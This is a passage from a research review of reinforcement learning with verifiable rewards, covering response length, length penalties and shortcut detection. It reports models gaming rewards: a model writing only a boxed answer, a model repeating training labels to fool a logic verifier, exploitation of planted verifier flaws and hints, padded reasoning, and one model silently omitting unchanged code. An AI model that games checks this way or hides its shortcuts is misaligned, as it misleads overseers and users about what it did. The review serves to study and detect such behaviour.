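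The longer responses were no better at finding the rows. Nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer. Both runs reached similar accuracy, so the format bonus did little more than keep the responses looking like reasoning.

To find out what the model was doing instead, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict its answers from simple features of the table, such as the number of rows, how often the values rise and the length of the longest unbroken rise. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer. R² was about 0 for the untrained model, 0.74 after training on the number alone and 0.87 with the format bonus. They conclude that training strengthened rules of thumb that suit the task.

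The model's predictable numbers and wrong rows together suggest that it uses a rule of thumb. R² alone isn't enough to show this, because the correct answer also depends only on the table and some of the features are approximate solutions, so a perfect solver's answers would be predictable too. Another model, rewarded for naming exactly the right rows, had an R² of 0.78, although it solved the problem much better.

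Rewarding the rows raised their majority-vote accuracy on the subsequence problem from about 8% to 42%, and that of the number from 58% to 63%. On activity scheduling, accuracy rose from 34% to 72% for the rows and from 68% to 74% for the number. A guess at the length earns nothing under this reward, so training is more likely to reinforce working the problem out. Alam and Rastogi saw similar trends when they repeated the answer-only runs with Llama-3.1-8B, but two puzzles and two small models are a narrow basis for general claims.

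### Collapse from a single problem

Guessing is even easier when the answer is fixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on one geometry problem whose answer is 40. A proper solution uses parallel lines, a labelled angle of 130° and a right angle. Some responses contained only `\boxed{40}`, and the verifier accepted them.

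| | Start of training | After 58 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 511 tokens | 46 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Most of the drop in length came in the first 20 training steps, before accuracy on the benchmarks fell. The model had learned to answer problems without working through them, even problems whose answers it had not memorised.

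The paper's training runs that each used one easy problem avoided this, and their final MATH-500 scores were between 65.0% and 68.6%, slightly above the untrained model's 64.0%. The model already solved those problems 70% to 88% of the time, so GRPO had plenty of worked solutions to reinforce. On hard problems, the model almost never succeeded at first, and the rare success, which GRPO reinforces strongly, could be a lucky guess.

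Seven of the ten runs on single hard problems ended with an average training reward of 0.98 or more, but their MATH-500 scores ranged from 48.0% to 71.4%, so the reward was not enough to identify which runs had gone wrong.

### Tasks with only two answers

If a task has two possible labels, a random guess is right half the time. Response length also collapsed in two experiments with such tasks, though neither involved mathematics.

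In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta trained models to judge whether content breaks a policy. When the models were rewarded for matching the correct label, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many contained almost nothing before the final "True" or "False". The measured rate of factual errors also fell, which the team attributes to the shorter text containing fewer statements that could be wrong. The team found no real improvement in how well the explanations reflected the policy.

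In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave Qwen3-8B two research ideas and asked which would score better on a benchmark. The reward was +3 for the right choice and −3 for the wrong one, plus up to 1 point for format. Partway through a run with DAPO, the model stopped writing any reasoning but kept earning the format points.

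It lost little by doing so. Accuracy in this test requires choosing the same, correct idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing scores 25%:

| Training | Original test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of labels, no reasoning | 77.1% | 63.4% |
| DAPO alone (reasoning disappeared or became repetitive) | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Written justifications first, then DAPO (coherent reasoning) | 71.4% | 61.8% |
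| Written justifications first, then Dr. GRPO (superficial reasoning) | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The run with coherent reasoning was no more accurate than the others, and it had the lowest score on the independent test. In the Dr. GRPO run, the justifications shrank during training until some included the claim that one idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Dropping the reasoning was a shortcut if people were going to rely on the explanations, but it was efficient if the aim was only to pick the better idea.

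### Answers that pass the check but miss the task

A model can take a shortcut without guessing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a logic benchmark in which the model has to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But the model can also just repeat the labels it was given, stating that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. A verifier that checks only whether the output gives each train the right direction accepts both answers.

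Their test, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same output again after renaming every train and car but keeping their colours and other properties the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. An output that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test needs no access to the model's chain of thought, so it also works on closed models.

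Models trained with RLVR, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, produced such shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR, produced none. Some outputs listed the trains openly, while others disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

Shortcuts were much more common on hard tasks, with 40 in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. They also increased with reasoning effort, as GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. A long chain of thought therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the model can use it to look for one.

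These model families differ in much more than RLVR, so comparing them is weak evidence about the cause. A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues is more convincing. They trained two copies of a model with Olmo 3's training method and changed only the verifier. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing when the ordinary check was the reward, but it stayed near zero when the renamed check was. The study covers a single logic benchmark, and the test doesn't transfer directly to most mathematics problems. A rule can be tested on renamed trains, but a numerical answer such as 40 can't be tested on a different triangle, so a tester has to alter the problem and run the model again.

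### Finding answers that come too early

Another approach is to test whether the model has its answer before it finishes reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) cut a chain of thought at several points and force the model to answer at each one. They plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning used. Their score, TRACE, is the area under this curve.

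The rewards below are invented to show the calculation:

| Share of the reasoning used | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer worked out step by step | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Answer known from the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a planted weakness to produce shortcuts on purpose. In one version, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of an otherwise ordinary solution. A response counted as a shortcut if it failed once the researchers changed the ID number to a wrong answer or repaired the verifier.

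In one setting, TRACE detected shortcuts from the ID number with an F1 score near the maximum of 1.0 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of shortcuts found). A 72-billion-parameter model that read the chain of thought scored about 0.7. Response length didn't reveal the shortcut, because it changed in much the same way in models with and without it. The models with the shortcut kept writing plausible solutions to problems whose answers they already had.

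ConfLens, the method in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does not need a verifier. After each reasoning step, it measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are when the model has to state an answer. If they concentrate on a few possibilities early in the response, the model has probably committed to an answer before deriving it.

The tests of ConfLens used three planted shortcuts: a note saying that a Stanford professor believes a certain answer is correct, an answer hidden in the prompt, and a biased verifier, which in mathematics accepted any multiple of 5. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

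| Shortcut | Mathematics, TRACE | Mathematics, ConfLens | Code, TRACE | Code, ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's note | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.637 |
| Hidden answer | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.708 | 0.774 |
| Biased verifier | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 0.773 |

ConfLens did better on code, while TRACE did better on two of the three mathematics shortcuts. The main practical difference is speed. ConfLens took 0.35 seconds per mathematics response, and TRACE took 3.82. The comparison needs some caution because the paper gives exactly the same three mathematics figures for TRACE as for a different method that counts how often sampled answers agree.

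The labels are also imperfect. In the two settings with hints, Zhang and colleagues call a response a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. A model that solves a problem half the time may fail without the hint by chance, so a response that ignored the hint can still be labeled a shortcut.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compares each forced early answer with the model's own final answer, so it needs neither the correct answer nor the reward. Its experiments also use hints in the prompt. In all these studies, researchers planted the shortcuts, and it is less clear how well the methods would detect a rule of thumb like the one in the subsequence problem. The methods also need some written reasoning to truncate. Wang and colleagues left one coding run out of their comparison because the model had stopped writing a chain of thought.

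A model can reach an answer early without cheating. It may see the answer to an easy problem at once, or work it out in the first third of a response and spend the rest checking it. Wang and colleagues allow for this by using the model's average score before training as the threshold. But the score could also rise harmlessly if training makes the model better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

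### When the long text is padding

A response can also be long without being carefully reasoned. Mule and colleagues tried to stop their model from dropping its reasoning by penalising responses of fewer than 600 characters, and also adjusted the KL term. This led the model to repeat three or four sentences before giving its label. The longer responses contained no more reasoning than slightly shorter ones would have.

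Padding also appears in mathematics. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with one trillion parameters and ran comparisons on a smaller version with 104 billion. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 made the smaller model's responses much longer but barely increased its reward. They also compared two format rewards. One made responses grow uncontrollably without increasing the reward, while the other taught the model to stop properly.

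Tang and colleagues then took the trained trillion-parameter model's shortest correct response to each question and had the model delete whatever it judged redundant, which removed much of the text. They trained the original base model to imitate these shortened solutions. The new model wrote more concisely, and its score rose from 84.2% to 88.1% on the 2026 AIME and from 66.2% to 71.2% on a harder competition, HMMT February 2026.

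The deleted text can't have been essential. The cause of the increase in accuracy is less clear, because imitating only correct solutions may help by itself, and restarting from the base model also cleared numerical errors that had built up during training.

### Tests that separate efficiency from a shortcut

The tests below compare a model before and after its responses became shorter:

| Test | Efficient reasoning | Shortcut |
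|---|---|---|
| Harder problems not used in training | Accuracy holds, and the model writes more when it needs to | Accuracy falls, and responses stay short |
| Intermediate results | Correct about as often as the final answer | Missing or wrong, even when the final answer is right |
| Many responses per problem | The model still solves as many problems at least once | More attempts add little, because the model repeats the same guess |
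| Order of changes in training | Length falls and accuracy on other problems holds | Length falls first, then accuracy on other problems |

Test problems need to be hard enough that missing reasoning lowers accuracy. Tang and colleagues trained their final model to work in three modes with different token limits. Compared with the longest mode, the medium one used 61% fewer tokens and lost only 0.6 points on the 2026 AIME, but 4.3 on HMMT. The shortest mode used 89% fewer tokens and lost 22.6 points on the 2026 AIME and 25.9 on HMMT, but only 10.9 on the 2024 AIME. A loss on hard problems doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, since it may have run out of tokens. One can check by raising the token limit and seeing whether the model uses the extra tokens. Hou and colleagues' shortened models passed this check, writing about three times as much on AIME as on MATH-500.

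The most direct evidence comes from intermediate results that a program can check. In activity scheduling, models often began with a list presented as sorted by end time. Even after training on the rows, the list was in exactly the right order only about 2% of the time, although the final schedules were often correct. The program that extracted the lists may have caused some of the failures, and a model can find the right schedule from a partly sorted list. Still, the written sorting step clearly didn't produce most of the answers.

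Rewarding only an intermediate step can backfire, so it is safer to use that step to test the model than as the whole reward. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only correct sorting, accuracy on the puzzle fell to almost zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. Switching to the ordinary reward after 10 updates restored accuracy, but switching after 30 did not.

For ordinary mathematics problems, a second model usually has to judge the steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scores whole solutions against criteria written for each problem. It looks especially for "miracle steps", where a flawed derivation suddenly arrives at the right answer. The paper links these steps to recalled answers by asking the model for the answer directly, without reasoning. It notes that this link is only a correlation and that some of the answers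 may just be easy to guess. The method also needs a strong model to write the criteria, so it is limited on problems that such models can't solve.

Sampling many responses is informative only if the answer is hard to guess. On activity scheduling, where the answer is at most 16, the untrained model gave the right number at least once in 256 attempts for almost every problem, but so would picking numbers from 1 to 16 at random. Even on AIME, with 1,000 possible answers, 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. For the subsequence model trained only on the number, the majority vote was about as accurate as the best of 256 attempts because the model kept giving the same answer. A model that knows a reliable method would also be consistent, so consistency suggests a shortcut only if accuracy is poor or the rows are wrong.

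A fall in response length can give early warning of a shortcut, but it is an ambiguous sign, because length also fell in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, whose accuracy rose. In the run on one geometry problem, the size of the fall was a better clue, because 46 tokens leave almost no room for the working of a competition problem. Most of that fall happened within 20 steps, so testing the model on other problems every few steps would have given the researchers a chance to stop the run before most of the damage.

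## What does an explicit length penalty add, and what are its side effects?

An explicit length penalty lowers the reward as a response gets longer, so a short correct response earns more than a long one. Comparing runs with and without a penalty shows how much shorter responses could be than they are under an accuracy reward alone. Depending on its design, a penalty can save tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, or it can teach the model to stop reasoning.

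### Penalising correct responses by relative length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a penalty that many later papers use as a baseline. A wrong response earns 0, and a correct response of length L earns

R = 1 − α·s(z), where z = (L − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from only the correct responses to the same problem. The function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 for very short responses to 1 for very long ones. The strength α is below 1, so any correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

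Arora and Zanette compute each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses in the group from its own reward. Unlike GRPO, they don't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows why, using two groups of eight responses with α = 0.2. In both groups, half of the correct responses have 2,000 tokens and half have 6,000, so z is −1 or +1.

| Group | Response | Reward | Advantage without the division | Advantage with GRPO's division |
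|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | Correct, 2,000 tokens (2) | 0.946 | +0.57 | +1.10 |
| Four correct | Correct, 6,000 tokens (2) | 0.854 | +0.46 | +0.89 |
| Four correct | Wrong (4) | 0 | −0.51 | −1.00 |
| All correct | 2,000 tokens (4) | 0.946 | +0.05 | +1.00 |
| All correct | 6,000 tokens (4) | 0.854 | −0.05 | −1.00 |

In the mixed group, correctness matters far more than length. With only an accuracy reward, the model would learn nothing from the all-correct group, but the length penalty gently pushes it toward short responses. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In an all-correct group, this cancels the weight α, as it does the weight of a format reward, and makes the push about twenty times as strong. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

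Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 3,200 problems for 100 steps. With α at 0.1, the larger model's responses on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and it lost 1 point of accuracy. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and it lost 2 points. At 0.4, length fell very quickly and the loss of accuracy was larger. They prove that the best possible model under their reward is still perfectly accurate, but the proof assumes a model that can learn any behaviour and doesn't establish whether training reaches that point.

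In Arora and Zanette's run with α = 0, which applies no length penalty, responses still became shorter on both MATH-500 and AIME. The token limit was 32,000, far above the usual response length, so cut-off responses are a weaker explanation here than in Bounhar and colleagues' runs. Arora and Zanette suggest that responses shortened because the models had only imitated DeepSeek-R1 and had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy.

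Compared with that run, training with α = 0.2 cut token use by another 22% on AIME and 77% on GSM8K. So the accuracy reward had not removed most of the unnecessary text on easy problems.

### Penalising easy problems more

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Just Enough Thinking*, depends on how often the model solves the problem:

R = c − β·L·max(p, 1/N)

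Here c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, p is the success rate in the group, and N is the group size. The paper's abstract describes the penalty as scaling inversely with the success rate, but in the formula the penalty rises as the success rate rises.

Xiang and colleagues set β to 10⁻⁷ for their main model. At that value, a 10,000-token response to a problem the model always solves loses only 0.001 in reward, which is negligible in a group that contains both correct and wrong responses. But they trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the length penalty, and the division scales those small differences up to full-sized advantages. Most of the pressure to shorten responses should therefore come from easy problems, as intended.

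On problems the model never solves, the formula has the unwanted effect of favouring the shortest wrong response as strongly as it favours the shortest correct one on an easy problem. This happens because all the responses in such a group have the same multiplier, 1/N, which cancels in the division.

After 100 steps, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview used about half as many tokens with little change in accuracy. It spent 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before. The same ratio was 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty and 2.81 for a ThinkPrune model. These tests capped responses at 4,096 tokens, and the original DeepScaleR model often needs more than twice that on AIME, so much of the rise in the ratio must come from shorter responses to easy problems.

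### Why a simple penalty can lower accuracy

The most obvious penalty subtracts a fixed amount γ per token from the reward for a correct answer, so a correct response of L tokens receives 1 − γL. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) identify two faults in this penalty in *Think Dense, Not Long*.

One side effect is that a fixed penalty per token reduces the reward most on hard problems, because their solutions are longer. Suppose the penalty γ is 1/10,000 per token. A correct 1,000-token solution to an easy problem then gets a reward of 0.9, while a correct 10,000-token solution to a hard one gets 0. In a group with two correct responses, of 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, and six wrong ones, the shorter correct response gets 0.8 and the other seven get 0. Training then discourages the long correct response as much as the wrong ones.

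The other fault, in their analysis, is that wrong responses dilute the length baseline. Before any division, the advantage of a correct response is

A = (1 − p) − γ(L − p·L̄)

where L̄ is the average length of the correct responses. A fair comparison would set L against L̄, but the wrong responses earn 0 and pull the baseline down to p·L̄. If a quarter of the responses are correct and they average 4,000 tokens, the baseline is 1,000, and a correct response of average length counts as 3,000 tokens too long.

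This argument probably overstates the harm. The shift is the same for every correct response in the group, so it doesn't change how strongly training prefers short ones to long ones. It reduces the advantage of being correct, but GRPO can undo that when it divides by the group's standard deviation. With γ at 1/10,000 and two correct responses of 4,000 tokens each in a group of eight, the penalty lowers their advantage from +0.75 to +0.45. After the division, their advantage is +1.73 with or without the penalty.

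Peng and colleagues compared the linear penalty with no penalty and with their own method, DDCA, on two 1.5-billion-parameter models:

| Starting model | Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Distilled model | No penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Distilled model | Linear penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
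| Distilled model | DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR | None | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| DeepScaleR | No penalty | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 |
| DeepScaleR | Linear penalty | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| DeepScaleR | DDCA | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

The linear penalty hurt performance mostly on school-level problems, where it cut responses by 75% and 87%. An excessive penalty on hard problems doesn't explain this well. Arora and Zanette's explanation fits better. Nearly every response to an easy problem is correct, so under GRPO, which Peng and colleagues used to train the linear version, length alone determines the advantages.

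DDCA calculates a separate advantage for length, compares correct responses only with each other, and multiplies the result by the success rate p. It also leaves out the division. Without the multiplication by p, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, or about one and a half problems. Without the comparison among correct responses, output on MATH-500 grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens, whereas it should have become shorter if dilution exaggerated the penalty.

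### Penalties on wrong responses, and the lazy penalty

A more dangerous design also penalises wrong responses for their length. In the reward for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the length term is

λ = 0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets the length reward λ. A wrong response gets λ only if λ is negative, and otherwise gets 0. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the shortest gets 0 and the longest gets −0.5, so training favours stopping early on problems the model fails to solve.

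Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this reward from the start of training on logic puzzles in *Shorten After You're Right*. Responses quickly collapsed to very short outputs, and accuracy became unstable. Penalising only correct responses avoided the worst of the collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the reason as an open question. Part of the reason may be that a penalty on correct responses gives every response in an all-wrong group the same reward, so these groups give the model no incentive to change its response length.

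Yuan and colleagues' own method, the lazy length penalty, adds two more conditions. It treats a correct response as equal in length to the shortest correct one if the difference is within a set tolerance, 200 tokens in the logic experiments. It also switches off when accuracy on the current batch is more than a set margin (5 points in those experiments) below the best so far. When the penalty is on, correct responses of 2,000, 2,150, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens get length rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

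On the logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 79% with ordinary training to 93%, while final responses shrank from 2,632 tokens to 535. The mathematics results were less dramatic. These are from the DeepScaleR setup, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Final tokens | Average tokens during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 47.2% | 3,072 | 2,523 |
| Kimi's reward, in a later stage | 46.8% | 1,678 | 2,523 |
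| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 35.5% | 1,537 | 1,517 |
| ThinkPrune | 45.8% | 1,621 | 1,589 |
| Lazy penalty | 48.0% | 1,700 | 1,692 |

The lazy penalty nearly halved the final length without losing accuracy, and unlike the later-stage version, it also saved tokens during training. The 0.8-point accuracy gain means little because part of it comes from solving one more AIME problem. In two other mathematics setups, final responses were 20% and 22% shorter than without a penalty, and accuracy stayed within two points. Yuan and colleagues found that keeping the penalty on regardless of accuracy made responses shorter but less accurate.

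### Target lengths and group-relative rescaling

Another approach is to add a bonus for correct responses that stay within a target length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes LASER, which gives a correct response a reward of 1, plus 0.5 if it is within the target. The token limit is much higher than the target, for example 16,384 against 4,096, so a long correct solution still receives 1 instead of being cut off.

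LASER-D replaces the single target length with three: one for problems the model solves less than a third of the time, one for those it solves between one and two thirds of the time, and one for those it solves more often. About every 20 steps, the program resets the targets using about 500 monitoring problems, based on how many complete, correct responses would fit within each length. In the later version of the paper, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a gain of 5.3 points on AIME 2024 with 64% fewer tokens.

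Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that depends on length:

R = c / (1 + α·L/L̄)

Here L̄ is the average length of all responses in the group, and c is again 1 or 0. They call this group relative reward rescaling, or GR³. A wrong response earns 0 at any length, so with these two-valued rewards GR³ penalizes length only in correct responses. GR³ differs from Arora and Zanette's penalty in comparing length with the mean instead of the standard deviation.

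The choice of formula matters on easy problems, where a model's responses can be almost the same length. Suppose half of the correct responses have 495 tokens and half have 505. Arora and Zanette's formula gives z values of −1 and +1, so the rewards are the same as if the lengths were 2,000 and 6,000 tokens. GR³ with α at 0.33 gives rewards of 0.754 and 0.750. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would still magnify this difference in an all-correct group, so Li and colleagues discard those groups.

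A short trial at the start of training sets α to the largest value at which a correct response of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. No value of α can protect every correct response from a negative advantage. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, some of the longer correct ones will usually fall below the group's average reward.

Li and colleagues found that Arora and Zanette's penalty reduced accuracy on MATH-500 after 800 steps, to 76.0% with α at 0.01 and 60.5% with α at 0.2, compared with 87.2% for GRPO without a penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was unaffected. They attribute the drop to the standard deviation of the lengths. But they describe their setup as using GRPO's standard advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Arora and Zanette had warned against that division. If this comparison used it too, that would also explain why a twentyfold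 difference in α barely changed the length of the responses (1,349 tokens and 1,265). Li and colleagues also trained for eight times as long as Arora and Zanette.

The NVIDIA team behind DLER disagrees that a better penalty is needed. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy under a plain token limit to poor optimisation, and they recommend normalising rewards over the whole batch, looser clipping and discarding uninformative groups. Li and colleagues tested public LASER and DLER models alongside their own, all trained from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model:

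| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| LASER-DE | 51.7% | 4,931 | 92.4% | 1,580 |
| DLER | 49.5% | 3,272 | 93.2% | 1,650 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

LASER-DE, a variant of LASER-D that encourages more exploration after wrong responses, saved about as many tokens as originally reported but didn't improve accuracy on AIME. DLER's responses were the shortest on AIME, but its accuracy dropped by about 3 points. The fairest comparison for GR³ is the GRPO run, because Li and colleagues trained both under the same conditions.

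### How much do penalties add?

The runs by Peng and colleagues and by Li and colleagues make it possible to separate the effect of a penalty from that of the accuracy reward. Each row compares training runs from the same starting model, and the figures are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Before training | Accuracy reward only | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B (Peng and colleagues, DDCA) | 6,612 tokens, 65.0% | 6,061 tokens, 68.1% | 4,908 tokens, 68.5% |
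| DeepScaleR 1.5B (Peng and colleagues, DDCA) | 4,522 tokens, 72.5% | 4,182 tokens, 72.5% | 3,095 tokens, 72.2% |
| Distilled 1.5B (Li and colleagues, GR³) | 11,770 tokens, 52.1% | 10,774 tokens, 59.6% | 5,721 tokens, 62.2% |
| Distilled 7B (Li and colleagues, GR³) | 9,406 tokens, 68.4% | 8,970 tokens, 71.1% | 5,340 tokens, 73.5% |

Responses shrank by 5% to 8% with the accuracy reward alone and by 26% to 51% with a length penalty, which left accuracy about the same or better. The 5% to 8% reduction may be partly due to the token limits, which were 8,192 in Peng and colleagues' training and 16,384 in Li and colleagues'. Although the average length fell, responses to easier problems grew, for example from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens on MATH-500 in the 7-billion-parameter GRPO run.

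*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports the same ordering. Training without a penalty already made responses more efficient, and adding one shortened them further while preserving accuracy. Compared with these results, the halving that Bounhar and colleagues obtained without a penalty is unusually large. On hard problems, their starting model wrote far more than their token limit allowed, and the runs in the table did so to a lesser extent. Adding a penalty to their setup would show how much unnecessary text was left.

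### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Accuracy should hold while shortening removes only padding, and fall once the model starts to drop useful steps. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota tested this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* by training many versions of the same models with length penalties of different strengths.

They trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on the DAPO problems with DAPO's overlong penalty switched off. The token limit was 16,000, and fewer than 10% of responses exceeded it at the start. All versions of a model trained for the same number of steps. For the distilled model, they compared GRPO's and DAPO's averaging without a penalty, Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP, and DRPO, which gives short correct responses more weight in the loss. For the two Qwen3 models, they compared only DAPO's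 averaging and ALP.

On all four mathematics tests, the distilled model's accuracy rose with average response length and then levelled off or fell, whichever penalty the researchers varied. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best ALP version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

Raising the distilled model's test-time limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't change the pattern, so truncation of long responses alone doesn't explain it. Comparing the versions after equal computing time, which gives those with short responses more training steps, didn't remove the loss at short lengths either.

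However, Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best ALP version. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four tests, both Qwen3 models kept improving as responses got longer, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length therefore depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. The main comparison also favours ALP somewhat, because it compares the best of several ALP runs with a single unpenalised setting. The 5.2-point difference on AIME is about one and a half problems.

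To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and looked at the most common answer. Longer responses made that answer correct on more problems, but beyond a certain length they also made individual answers vary more around it.

In an invented example with ten problems, a model with medium-length responses gives the right answer 90% of the time on six problems and rarely on the others, so its accuracy in a single attempt is about 54%. A model with longer responses gives the right answer 70% of the time on seven problems and rarely on the others, for an accuracy of about 49%. The second model is worse in a single attempt but better in a majority vote over many responses, because the right answer is its most common one on seven problems instead of six. Someone who plans to take such a vote may therefore want a weaker length penalty than someone who will use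 the first response.

Responses can also shorten because training has gone wrong. In their preliminary runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and no length penalty, they first made several updates from each large batch of responses. Responses got shorter, and scores on MATH-500 and AIME fell. When they made only one update per batch, responses grew and scores stayed stable. In the unstable run, the token probabilities computed by the generation and training software increasingly diverged.

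### Length in published training recipes

Model developers have mostly applied length rewards late or in a limited form. According to Yuan and colleagues, the Kimi team added its length reward only in a later stage of training, because using it early could harm training. The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* reports that the developers of Light-R1, a 2025 model, capped the bonus for short correct answers to prevent an early collapse in response length. DAPO's penalty begins only near the token limit. In 2026, Ring-Zero's developers instead had the base model imitate shortened solutions.

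### Shortcuts outside mathematics

Training with a length penalty on mathematics can change how a model approaches other tasks. Experiments in early 2026 trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's reward on 2,400 of their problems, using the same advantage without the division. Mathematical accuracy appeared to hold, but it was checked with only one response per AIME 2025 problem.

One task asked the model to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one, "independant". The original model was right 94% of the time and usually checked the text word by word. After 100 training steps with the length penalty's α at 0.4, accuracy was 84%. In half of the failures, the model had checked the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. It chose this approach at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording. Asking it to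 think step by step restored word-by-word checking. With about 100 attempts per model, the drop in accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In a programming task, the model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. After training with a stronger length penalty, it often left out later methods that needed no changes. Its performance recovered when the experimenters reordered the code so that a later method did need a change. The model was still making the necessary edits but skipping the copying of unchanged code. Someone who ran the returned file would still find parts missing, and a language model reading the chain of thought couldn't detect the decision to omit them.

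Other changes were smaller. The penalised models gave shorter refusals with fewer explanations to requests involving fraud or deception. Responses to ordinary chat requests showed no clear difference in made-up facts, confusion or tone when judged by a language model.

### Does a penalty make the reasoning less honest?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it states what led to the answer. A length penalty might reduce faithfulness by encouraging the model to leave things out. To test faithfulness, researchers usually give the model a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and examine the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.

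Arora and Zanette reported that their penalty made models less faithful. The 2026 experiments showed the opposite for Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The more that training shortened responses on mathematics, the more often the models wrote that they had relied on the hint.

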